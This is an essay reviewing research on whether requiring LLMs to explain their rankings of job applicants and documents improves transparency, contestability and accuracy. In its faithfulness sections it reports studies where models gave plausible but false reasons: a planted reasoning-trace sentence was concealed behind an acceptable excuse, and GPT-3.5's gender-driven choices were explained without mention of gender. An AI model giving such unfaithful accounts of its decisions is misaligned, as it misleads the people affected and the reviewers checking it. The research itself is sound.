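# Requiring AI systems to explain how they rank candidates: effects on transparency, contestability and accuracy

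## How AI systems rank candidates and where a rationale enters

Large language models (LLMs) generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Employers use them to screen job applicants, search systems use them to order documents, and AI developers use them to judge competing answers to the same question. Each task produces a ranking of candidates, which may be people, documents, summaries or answers. Because an LLM produces text, an organisation can also require it to provide a rationale, a passage giving the reasons for a candidate's score or place. Supporters of this requirement expect it to open the ranking to inspection, give rejected applicants grounds for a challenge, and make the ranking more accurate.

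In an invented example, five applicants, A to E, apply for a nursing job, and the hospital has two interview places. An LLM compares each application with the job description and gives it a score between 0 and 1, without writing any reasons: A 0.86, B 0.74, C 0.61, D 0.35, E 0.08. The hospital interviews A and B. C, who scored 0.13 below B, asks the hospital why it didn't offer them an interview.

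### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise ranking

Scores like these come from pointwise ranking, in which the model sees one candidate at a time and a program then sorts the candidates by score. The model need not write the score as a number. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained LLMs to output "true" if a passage was relevant to a search query and "false" if it was not. Before it outputs a token, a language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The ranker keeps the logits of the two words and turns them into a probability:

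R = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false))

Applicant A's probability of 0.86 would mean that the logit for "true" is about 1.8 higher than the logit for "false". For C, the gap would be about 0.45. The one-word answer would be "true" for A, B and C, so only the probability distinguishes them.

Pointwise ranking, which scores each candidate separately, works only if a given score means the same thing in every application. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, argued that such calibration is very hard to achieve and unnecessary, since a ranking needs only relative order. Scores are also hard to compare between models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four LLMs on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and looked for the cutoff score out of 100 that best matched each model's own decisions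 to shortlist or reject. The cutoff was 53 for one model and 73 for two others.

In pairwise ranking, the model is given two candidates and picks the better one. Qin and colleagues run every pair twice, with the order swapped. A candidate earns one point for winning both times and half a point if the two answers conflict. Five applicants make ten pairs, so the model answers twenty prompts. If every answer agreed with the direct scores, A would have 4 points, B 3, C 2, D 1 and E none. If the model instead picked whichever of B and C came second, each would have 2.5 points, and Qin and colleagues' fallback rule would give the last interview place to whichever of them was higher in the original list. Roy and colleagues found order effects of this kind in hiring prompts. All four models they tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the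 time when it came first. Another drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for a hundred candidates, so practical versions use sorting methods that skip most comparisons.

Listwise ranking puts several candidates into one prompt and asks for their order. The early study *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) numbered the passages and had the model output a string such as "2 > 3 > 1", with no score behind it. For lists too long for one prompt, it ranked the last 20 passages, moved the window ten places towards the top, and repeated. The nursing list would come out as "A > B > C > D > E", which hides the fact that C was close to B and D was not close to C. Models sometimes drop a candidate from the list or name one twice, and a different input order can give a different ranking. Even so, *ResRank* (2026), a more recent system for ranking documents, describes listwise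 ranking as the most effective of the three approaches. (A fourth, setwise ranking, has the model pick a subset of relevant documents from a larger group, according to *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025).)

The ranking method limits what a rationale can truthfully contain. In pointwise ranking, the model scores each application without access to the others. A rationale for one candidate's score can cover that candidate and the job requirements, but any explanation of why another candidate ranked higher is reconstructed afterward.

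### Before the score, after it, or not at all

An LLM generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. A written rationale can therefore influence a score only if it comes before the score, and even then it may not.

Prompts used in hiring research differ in whether they include a rationale and where it appears. The prompt in *Bias in the Tails* (2026) allows only ratings from 1 to 10 on competence, agency and fit, with no other text. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT-3.5 summarise each teaching applicant's qualifications in prose and then give ratings from 1 to 5. The summary is not quite a set of reasons, but it comes before the ratings, where reasons could affect them. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) had the model compare two profiles, give the number of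 the better one, and then add a very short explanation. Because this explanation follows the choice, it is an after-the-fact rationale.

When a prompt contains several candidates, the model can give reasons for each one in turn. *MARVEL* (2026), a document-search system, instructs its ranker to reason about why each document is relevant or irrelevant before listing them in order. The model can also contrast candidates, as in "I placed C below B because C's application shows no intensive-care experience". Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied such contrasts on questions about films and people that required the model to choose among short profiles. Across 40 questions and three models, a contrastive rejection appeared in 20.8% of cases unprompted and in 72.5% when the prompt asked for one. Accuracy was 68.4% without the request and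 68.2% with it. At least in this setting, an organisation can usually get contrasts by asking for them, but should not expect the request alone to improve the model's choices.

Whether the rationale comes before or after the verdict seems to matter. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met listed criteria, with a critique before the verdict, after it, or absent. Putting the verdict first and the critique second gave the best agreement with the reference labels in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, the critique also supported the verdict more often in this order than when the critique came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken critique can lead a weaker model to a mistaken verdict. Their judges were small open models and their reference labels were majority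 votes of three larger ones, so I would not apply the result to a frontier model reading job applications. Agreement between critique and verdict is also weak evidence about the critique, because a text written to justify a verdict ought to agree with it.

### Reasoning traces and rationales for the record

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is working text that the user may never see. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) prints a trace from a listwise ranker. The trace notes that one passage names a filming location outright, compares two others, includes a check of the reasoning so far, and ends with the order. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes the plans in such traces as free-form scaffolding for the ranking decision, with no structure that other components could use. A rationale for the record,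 unlike a trace, is meant to be read by a reviewer or an applicant.

One system can produce both a reasoning trace before its choice and an explanation after it, and the two need not agree. The recruitment prompt that asked for the choice before the explanation was run on o3-mini, a reasoning model, so the output had a trace, then the choice, then a short explanation.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They planted a sentence in the reasoning trace telling the model to leave out an expected name, in this case Einstein. The expected name appeared in over 99% of lists without the planted sentence and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the wording. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. When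 the planted reason was hatred of humans, the models disclosed it in only 1.0% to 17.9% of their answers. More often they gave a more acceptable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Although planted text is an artificial kind of reasoning, the experiment shows that a trace can change a list while the model later gives a different reason for the result.

### Three benefits, three kinds of evidence

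Accuracy is the easiest of the expected benefits to test. Researchers have the system rank the same candidates with and without written reasons, then compare both rankings with a trusted one, without needing to read the reasons. Transparency requires knowing whether the rationale reports what actually produced the ranking. Researchers usually check this with a counterfactual test, in which they change one feature of the input and see whether the decision changes. Contestability, an affected person's ability to challenge a decision on its grounds and have it corrected, also depends on reviewers, appeal procedures and, in some places, legal duties to explain.

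Requiring a rationale can improve transparency, contestability or accuracy without improving the other two. Writing reasons might lead a model to use more of each application and rank candidates better, even if the reasons misstate what decided the ranking. If C were told only that two applicants scored higher, the rationale would be true but would give C nothing to dispute. Research on document ranking shows similar trade-offs. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes Rank1, a pointwise ranker whose written reasoning makes its judgments explicitly explainable, but also reports that several studies found pointwise rankers did worse with reasoning than with direct scoring. It also describes TFRank, which learns to reason in training but outputs only scores in use, so its users have no reasoning to inspect even if reasoning improves its rankings.

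### Faithful and plausible rationales

A rationale is faithful if it correctly reports the factors that produced the ranking, and plausible if readers find it convincing. The danger is a rationale that is plausible but unfaithful. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use the term "rationalization bias" for systematically producing such rationales.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) defines two forms of unfaithfulness by cause and effect. A rationale is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the decision and unsound if it cites a factor that did not, and it can easily be both. If a gap in C's employment history lowered the score and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale is incomplete. If the rationale attributes the score to a missing certificate, but adding the certificate would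 leave the score at 0.61, the rationale is unsound.

Luo and colleagues reproduce a real case of incompleteness, also about nursing, from earlier work by Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to say which of two people was more qualified, an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. With only the genders swapped, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in about 85% of trials and age in well over half, but never gender. One explanation cited the younger candidate's problem-solving and another, after the swap, cited the older candidate's experience, and a reviewer who saw only one of them would find it satisfactory.

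Checking the reasons against the application would not have exposed the problem either, because a stated reason may be true of the applicant but have played no part in the decision. Roy and colleagues run that kind of check in their audit, comparing stated reasons with the résumé and the screening rules, and they say explicitly that it cannot establish whether the reasons are faithful to the model's internal computation.

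The fullest statement of what faithfulness demands is Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They set four conditions for a reasoning trace to count as a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would change the answer. A step that could be replaced by its opposite without consequence does not belong in the explanation.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion really rests on the reasoning, and not on something else that the reasoning dresses up.
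- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the proper standards for its subject, such as logic or law.

Barez and colleagues use "soundness" to mean good reasoning, whereas Luo and colleagues use it to mean citing only real influences. The first definition also fits poorly with the other three conditions that Barez and colleagues set. They concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, yet they treat all four conditions as jointly necessary. For ranking people, the definition of Luo and colleagues seems better. If the hospital's model ranked C lower for living in the wrong district, a rationale disclosing this would report bad reasoning, but C would need that information to contest the ranking.

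Barez and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 papers on chain of thought, posted between April 2024 and June 2025, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain of thought accurately describes the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so. An LLM classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is an estimate.

One objection they consider is that people rationalise too, so the standard is too strict. They answer that in critical matters human accounts are cross-examined against documents, while traces seldom are. I think a better objection is that on hard problems a model cannot reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps, which makes the trace part of the computation. They largely accept this and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. This gives little reason to trust written explanations of rankings, because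 the hospital's model scored all five applicants without writing any reasoning, so any reasons it wrote would not be needed to produce the scores.

### Two routes to the ranking

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) explain in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* why reasoning written before an answer may not fully account for it. Information from the prompt can reach the answer through the written reasoning or directly, and both routes are normally open. In the reasoning version of the ranker that Jedidi and colleagues studied, the model computes the logits for "true" and "false" from the query, the passage and the reasoning together, so the passage can still affect the score directly.

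Jia and colleagues derive three properties of the reasoning from this picture, where P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. The reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, meaning the entropy H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. It is necessary if disturbing the reasoning changes the answer.

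A rationale can be sufficient to predict a score without being necessary to produce it. A rationale listing C's strengths and one missing qualification might let any reader guess a score near 0.6, which makes it sufficient. If the model would have produced 0.61 whatever the text contained, the rationale was not necessary, and the score came directly from the model's input. Readers can't detect this from the rationale alone; someone has to alter the reasoning and run the model again. Some procedures try to stop the model from bypassing its rationale by having it score from its written notes alone, but an ordinary prompt that asks for reasons and then a score still allows this.

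## Accuracy when each candidate is scored alone

A model may give a different score if it writes out its reasons first. Most tests of whether this improves the ranking have used documents. In pointwise ranking, where each document is scored alone, trained rankers have so far usually ordered documents less accurately when they wrote out their reasoning first.

### Measuring a ranking with NDCG@10

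To compare the accuracy of two rankings, researchers need a trusted grade for each candidate and a way of checking each ranking against the grades. For documents, the standard measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places, or NDCG@10. Suppose an expert panel grades the five nursing applicants for suitability and gives A 3, B 2, C 1, and D and E 0. The measure divides each grade by a number that grows with the applicant's place in the ranking, then adds up the results:

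DCG = (1st grade) / log₂(2) + (2nd grade) / log₂(3) + (3rd grade) / log₂(4) + ...

The first three divisors are 1, 1.585 and 2. The order A, B, C, D, E gives 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76, the highest total these grades allow. A ranker that swaps A and B gets 2 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 4.39, and dividing by the highest total gives an NDCG of 0.92. (Some versions of the formula replace each grade with 2^grade − 1, which gives the best candidates more weight.) Swapping B and C lowers the NDCG less, to 0.97, but it is the worse mistake for the hospital because it changes who gets one of the two interview places, while swapping A and B does not.

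Papers average the result over many queries and multiply it by 100, so a one-point difference means 0.01. In most experiments below, a keyword search method called BM25 first fetches 100 passages for each query. The LLM then reorders them, and only its top ten count toward the score.

### Two versions of the score

The direct score is the probability R defined earlier, which the ranker computes from its logits for "true" and "false" given the query q and the passage p. A ranker that reasons writes a trace r first, and the same formula then includes it:

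R = exp(z_true(q, p, r)) / (exp(z_true(q, p, r)) + exp(z_false(q, p, r)))

In hiring, q would be the job description and p the application. The model could write many different traces for the same application, so a second run may produce a different trace and a different score.

### The same training data, with and without reasoning

Earlier papers had reported good results for rankers that reason, but often compared them with rankers that had been trained differently. Jedidi and colleagues trained both kinds on the same set of about 386,000 pairs of queries and passages from MS MARCO, a collection built from real web searches. For each pair, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had already written a reasoning trace and a verdict of relevant or not relevant. One ranker learned to write the trace and then the verdict, while the other learned to give only the verdict. The researchers did this with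 Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

They tested the rankers on five MS MARCO test sets and on BRIGHT, a benchmark of twelve sets of questions whose relevant passages are hard to recognise without reasoning. If writing out reasons helps at all, it should help on BRIGHT. *ERANK* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one BRIGHT question, which asks how many guests a party needs before four of them must all know each other or all be strangers. The relevant passage states Ramsey's theorem without mentioning parties.

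| Model | Test | Direct scoring | Reasoning | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MS MARCO | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| 3B | MS MARCO | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| 7B | MS MARCO | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| 1.5B | BRIGHT | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3B | BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7B | BRIGHT | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

Before rounding, direct scoring led by 5.3, 3.7 and 5 points on MS MARCO, from the smallest model to the largest, and by 3.4, 1 and 3.2 points on BRIGHT. Despite these averages, reasoning did better at 3B on six of the twelve BRIGHT sets, including Stack Overflow questions, where it scored 24.3 against 16.9. At 7B it kept its lead on only one of those six, a set of competition mathematics problems on which both rankers scored very low (5.9 against 4.6).

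The last column of the table comes from a second experiment on the reasoning rankers. Jedidi and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace with a single sentence saying the thinking was finished, so the model had to give its verdict without reasoning first. At 7B this raised the BRIGHT score by 3 points, almost to the level of the ranker that had never learned to reason. The 1.5B model, the smallest, lost 4 points, so it depended on its reasoning for the harder questions.

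A separate group got the same result with newer models. In *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on the same data, with and without the traces. Direct scoring led on BRIGHT by 9.0 points with the 4B model and 6.1 with the 8B model. On BEIR, a broader collection of search tasks, it led by 5.3 and just over 4 points, respectively.

### Scores pushed to the extremes

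Reasoning does not seem to make these models worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. When Jedidi and colleagues counted every score above 0.5 as "relevant", the 7B reasoning ranker classified passages better on four of the five MS MARCO sets than the same ranker with reasoning switched off. It still ranked them worse, which they attribute to the written reasoning pushing scores towards 0 or 1, an effect they call polarization.

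The distribution of scores on one MS MARCO test set, DL19, fits this explanation. Both the direct ranker and the reasoning ranker scored about 70% of passages below 0.1. The direct ranker scored 11.4% between 0.1 and 0.9 and 19.7% above 0.9. The reasoning ranker scored almost none between 0.1 and 0.9 and 29.0% above 0.9. With its reasoning switched off, 21.4% of its scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

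One query in the study is about how to help a jammed finger. The passage compares jammed fingers with broken ones and mentions in passing that a splint can treat both. The direct ranker gave it 0.374. The reasoning ranker's trace correctly describes the passage as "somewhat relevant", but ends with "true" on the grounds that the passage only has to be relevant at all, not complete. The resulting score of 0.999 does not reflect that the passage is only somewhat relevant.

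The training procedure probably accounts for much of this. If a share s of similar training examples has the label "true", the usual training loss for a score R is:

loss = −[s · log(R) + (1 − s) · log(1 − R)]

This is smallest when R equals s. A direct ranker trained on many passages like the one about the finger, some labelled "true" and some "false", therefore learns to give them middling scores. The reasoning ranker learns from traces and labels that DeepSeek-R1 wrote together, so "true" nearly always follows a trace that argues for it. After such a trace, the best score is close to 1, however weak the passage. The score in effect measures how well the verdict fits the trace, which is of little use for ordering passages.

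Suppose the hospital now requires a rationale before each nursing applicant's score. The rationales for A, B and C all conclude that the applicant is suitable, and all three get 0.99, while D and E get 0.01. The verdicts are the same as before, but the hospital has two interview places for three tied applicants. Choosing among the three at random would give C an interview two times out of three and lower the average NDCG from 1 to about 0.90. If C loses the draw, C's rationale will explain why C is suitable but not why C was rejected.

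Real scores rarely tie exactly. Candidate A might get 0.9991 and candidate C 0.9993, so a program could still sort them. Lu and colleagues broke ties by the gap between the two logits, which can separate scores that look identical, but scoring with reasoning was still less accurate than scoring without it. These tiny differences may depend more on how firmly the reasoning trace is worded than on the candidate.

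Lu and colleagues also found that reasoning made the scores less reliable as probabilities. To calculate the expected calibration error, they grouped candidates by score, compared the average score in each group with the share that were relevant, and averaged the gaps. If ten applicants score 0.99 and eight are suitable, the gap for that group is 0.19. On BEIR, the error was 0.105 for direct scoring and 0.151 with reasoning.

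They also found a shift towards "true". On MS MARCO, the 8B reasoning ranker accepted 35.9% of relevant passages, against 25.5% for the direct ranker, but it rejected only 85.5% of irrelevant ones, against 94.2%. The average of the two rates is no lower for the reasoning ranker. But at these rates, in a pool of 100 candidates with 10 good ones, the direct ranker would accept about 3 good candidates and 5 bad ones, and the reasoning ranker about 4 good and 13 bad. The same problem would arise for a popular job with few suitable applicants.

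### Attempts at repair

If polarization is the cause, spreading the scores out should help. Jedidi and colleagues had the 7B ranker generate eight traces for each passage and averaged the resulting scores. About 20% of scores returned to the middle, and accuracy rose from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT. Direct scoring was still more accurate on both and used a fraction of the computation.

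If the hospital averaged C's scores from eight traces, five ending in "true" at 0.99 and three in "false" at 0.01, the result would be 0.62, close to the direct score of 0.61. A and B, with more traces in their favour, would again rank above C. The hospital would also have to decide which of C's eight rationales to show, when three support rejection and none alone explains a score of 0.62.

Another remedy is a finer scale. Cai and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, give whole-number scores from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no. Accuracy rose from 20.8 to 23.2 on BRIGHT and from 60.9 to 66.1 on MS MARCO test sets. They multiply each score by the probability the model assigned to it, which separates candidates with the same score. Oddly, this can also rank a lower score above a higher one, since a 7 at 95% probability (6.65) beats an 8 at 80% (6.4). Their main comparison doesn't include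 a ranker that was trained on the same data but scores without reasoning. It therefore shows that a finer scale helps a ranker that reasons, but not whether that ranker would beat one that doesn't.

The most thorough attempt to close the gap between reasoning and direct scoring is *Beyond Polarization*, by researchers at Tencent and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. They first tested whether the gap would close in larger models, using seven Qwen models of up to 32B parameters. They trained one version of each model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and another on the same labels without the traces. Direct scoring was more accurate in 20 of 21 comparisons. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 73.7 on DL19 directly and 70.1 with reasoning. A Llama model, from a different developer, also did better directly, scoring 73.7 compared with 67.2 with reasoning.

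Training on better-written reasons did not improve accuracy either. The team replaced DeepSeek-R1's traces with longer, more structured ones from Gemini-3-Pro, which human annotators preferred in 70% of 200 cases. The 14B Qwen3 model scored 65.7 on DL19 when trained on Gemini's traces and 66.8 when trained on DeepSeek-R1's. An organisation that chooses a ranking system by how well its rationales read could therefore pick a less accurate one.

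The team then tried three repairs, each aimed at a different suspected cause:

- Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, rewarded the reasoning models mainly for correct verdicts. They matched or beat direct scoring as classifiers in eight of nine tests, but still trailed as rankers in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.
- Finer labels, from 0 to 4, improved the reasoning rankers considerably. They improved the direct rankers too, which stayed 2.0 to 11.3 points ahead on DL19 and a similar set, DL20.
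- Separating the two jobs meant that one model wrote the rationale and another read it, together with the query and passage, and gave only the score. This narrowed most of the gaps, but direct scoring kept a lead of 0.4 to 7.9 points.

The repairs closed much of the gap in some cases. With finer labels, the 14B reasoning ranker scored 70.7 on DL19, above the ordinary direct ranker's 69.9 but below the 73.3 of a direct ranker that also had the finer labels. Requiring reasons therefore need not make an organisation's current ranking worse, but in these tests the same data produced a better ranking without them.

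Reasoning can still be useful in training. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TFRank*, trained a 0.6B model on a mixture of scores and written reasoning. It reached 18.3 on BRIGHT when it output only scores. When it reasoned first, it reached 9.5 and its scores were more concentrated. A version trained without the reasoning texts reached 16.3, so the model had learned something from them that it could use without writing out any reasoning.

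### What is lost in the text

The Tencent team attributes the remaining gap to text being too coarse to convey a ranking. Before it writes anything, the model has a continuous internal representation of how relevant a passage is. Direct scoring reads the score from that representation. A reasoning model first turns it into words, which can contain no more information than the representation did. A sentence can state whether a passage is above a threshold, which is enough to classify it, but is likely to lose the small difference needed to rank two good passages. For example, "meets most of the requirements" could describe both B and C.

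To test this, the team trained an 8B Qwen3 model to write a verdict, then a rationale, then the verdict again. The two verdicts were worded identically, so any difference in ranking had to come from the probabilities the model assigned to them. Ranking by the first verdict scored 72.7 on DL19, and ranking by the second scored 68.2. The scores were 69.2 and 66.0 on DL20, and 22.0 and 19.5 on BRIGHT.

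When the model reaches the second verdict in this probe, the first is already in the text, so the model can copy that one with near-total confidence. Some of the drop may therefore come from copying and not from the rationale. But copying cannot explain the whole drop, because an ordinary reasoning ranker of the same size, which has no earlier verdict to copy, did no better on DL19 (66.4).

The argument about information has a larger weakness. It would hold if the score depended on the rationale alone, but in the reasoning formula above the logits depend on q and p as well as r, so the model still has access to the passage when it gives its score. The same is true of the repair that used a separate scorer, so the fine distinctions need not be lost in either case. A more cautious reading is that the trace adds a firm conclusion, which the model has learned to follow. The team calls its account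 heuristic and allows that other training methods or designs might narrow the gap, for example by letting the scorer draw more freely on everything before the score.

In the probe, the first verdict ranked passages about as well as a direct scorer of the same size, which reached 71.2 on DL19, 69.1 on DL20 and 23.5 on BRIGHT. A hospital could therefore take the score first and have the model write its reasons afterwards, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, every rationale would then be a justification of a score already given.

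### Where reasoning won

The exceptions most relevant to employers involve models with no special training in ranking, since an employer may well use a general model without further training. *Beyond Polarization* also reports that such models scored higher with reasoning than without it: 15.3 against 11.1 for Qwen2.5-7B on BRIGHT, and 50.3 against 45.9 for Qwen3-8B on DL20. The smallest model, with 0.6B parameters, could not follow the instructions for direct scoring but managed the task when it wrote reasons first.

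These are exceptions even among untrained models. Direct scoring won 14 of 18 comparisons, four of them by less than a point. Reasoning won three, and one was a tie. The largest gap was for the newest 32B model on DL20, where direct scoring led by 65.5 to 52.2. Among trained models, reasoning won only with Qwen2.5-14B on BRIGHT, by 22.6 to 22.1. The pattern suggests that reasoning helps models that are too weak to judge relevance directly and tends to make stronger models less accurate, although Qwen2.5-14B does not fully fit.

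### Spread in the scores of LLM judges

An employer without a trained ranker would probably ask a general model for a mark, as developers do when they use LLMs to judge answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests whether reasoning flattens those marks too. Its LLM judges scored answers from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. The paper examines both the printed mark and the probability of every possible mark. If a judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 for one answer, and 80% on 7 and 20% on 8 for another, it prints 7 for both, but the weighted averages are 7.4 and 7.2.

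Explanations made these distributions narrower. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with known preferences, GPT-4o's average standard deviation on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.101 and 0.060. This standard deviation measures the spread of possible marks for a single answer, whereas polarization concerns the spread of scores across candidates. The two can cause similar problems, because a judge that puts almost all its probability on a 7 for both answers gives little basis for ranking them.

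How much accuracy fell when explanations were required depended heavily on the model. With the weighted averages, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better answer 79.3% of the time without explanations and 72.7% with them, while GPT-4o fell only from 88.0% to 87.4%. When the researchers used only GPT-4o's printed mark, explanations raised its accuracy slightly, from 84.0% to 85.1%. Requiring a short explanation may therefore barely reduce the accuracy of a strong general model. However, Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt for each setting, and none of their judges is a current model.

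Some evidence favours explanations. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that LLM judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when researchers removed the reasoning. On hard comparisons, weaker models became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved. Consistency matters because applicants with similar records expect similar treatment, but a consistent judge can still be inaccurate if it repeats the same mistake every time.

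Marks can also bunch together for reasons unrelated to written reasoning. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges mark each answer in a pair separately. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B gave both answers the same mark in about 44% of pairs, and even the worse answers averaged between 7 and 8. The spread of marks also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on solutions to research-level mathematics, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used most of a 10-point scale, while two Qwen3 models gave nearly everything a mark close to 10. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing the scale can shift the marks even when the judge, answers and criteria stay the same.

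One result from Girrbach and colleagues counts against polarization as a full explanation. When they asked for only a "yes" or "no" and used the probability of "yes" as the score, most scores were close to 0 or 1 even without written reasoning. Ranking by these scores still identified the better answer at least as often as ranking by ordinary marks out of ten. Small differences between extreme scores can still order candidates well, so a lopsided distribution may signal a bad ranking but doesn't prove one.

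### From passages to people

None of the ranking experiments above used job applications, and Lu and colleagues state that their work involved no human subjects or personal data. Judging the merit of people differs from judging the relevance of passages. A grader can usually judge a passage by reading it alongside the query, but a nurse's suitability depends on much that the application leaves out, and the hospital never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. It therefore has no trusted set of grades from which to calculate an NDCG for a ranking of applicants.

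The differences could favour either reasoning or direct scoring. A job description may list a dozen requirements, and a model that works through them in writing, sometimes as a scorecard, might catch qualifications that a single direct score would miss. Hiring would then be more like the cases where weak models gained from reasoning. But shortlisting depends on telling apart the applicants nearest the cutoff, and the reasoning rankers lost small distinctions between good candidates. Comparing applicants in one prompt reduces the need for such finely graded scores, and some rankers that work this way, called listwise rankers, have gained from reasoning.

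These gaps were measured on open models of 32B parameters or fewer, so their sizes should not be assumed to apply to a frontier model reading applications. The risk that written reasons flatten the scores is easier to check. An employer can score the same applications with and without written reasons and count how many share the top mark or score above 0.99, without having to grade the applications on merit. If forty applicants for two interview places all score 0.99 when the model has to give reasons, something other than those reasons will decide who gets an interview.

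## Accuracy when candidates are compared with each other

Written reasoning usually lowered accuracy in pointwise ranking, but results have been better in listwise ranking. Three groups that trained listwise document rankers in 2025 found that reasoning improved the order, mostly by one to four points. The gain depends on the training, and another group found no overall benefit.

### Why comparison may suit written reasoning

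If a model writes its reasons and then scores nursing applicants B and C separately, both might get 0.99. A model that reads both applications together can write that B has worked in intensive care and C has not, and rank B above C without turning that difference into a score.

In *Rank-K* (2025), Yang, Yates and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rank about 100,000 lists of 10 to 20 web passages. In the reasoning traces they inspected, the model usually summarised each passage in a few phrases, sorted the passages into groups, ordered each group, joined the groups into one ranking and then checked the result. Its output averaged about 2,400 tokens per list, more than twice the length of the prompt.

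Generating one reasoning trace for a whole list can still be faster than generating one for every candidate. In *ReasonRank*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that their listwise ranker ran 2 to 2.7 times as fast as a pointwise reasoning ranker of the same size.

### Listwise rankers with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues built about 13,000 training examples from web searches and from questions on science, coding and mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 generated a reasoning trace and a ranking for each. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model to imitate both, then used reinforcement learning to reward good rankings. They trained other copies on the same rankings without the traces.

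Listwise rankers process long lists through a moving window of 20 passages, and only the top ten in each window go on to the next. NDCG@10 can favour an order that loses a relevant passage at this step. If two passages in a window are relevant, placing them 1st and 11th scores 0.61 but drops one of them, while placing them 9th and 10th scores 0.36 and keeps both. Liu and colleagues therefore added rewards for the share of relevant passages in the top ten and for similarity to DeepSeek-R1's order. With NDCG@10 as the only ranking reward, the final score was 1.54 points lower.

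Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, used reinforcement learning alone, on the same 7B model. They had only 179 queries with graded passages, but drew many different lists of 20 passages for each, which gave them 12,000 examples. The main part of the reward was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

reward = (new NDCG − initial NDCG) / (best possible NDCG − initial NDCG)

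If a list starts at 0.5, could reach 0.9 and the model brings it to 0.7, this part of the reward is 0.5.

For Rank-K, Yang and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and rankings. They trained a second version on the rankings alone. They tested both on DL19, DL20 and three collections of translated news, with candidates from BM25 and from a stronger search method, SPLADE-v3.

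| Ranker | Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonRank 7B, imitation only | BRIGHT | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| ReasonRank 7B, with reinforcement learning | BRIGHT | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| REARANK 7B | DL19 and DL20 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| REARANK 7B | BEIR | 54.6 | 52.9 |
| REARANK 7B | BRIGHT | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Rank-K 32B | Five sets, BM25 candidates | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Rank-K 32B | Five sets, SPLADE-v3 candidates | 64.2 | 62.1 |

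The BRIGHT scores of ReasonRank and REARANK are not comparable because ReasonRank started from much better search results. Within each row, the reasoning version did better. For Rank-K, it did better in all ten combinations of test set and search method.

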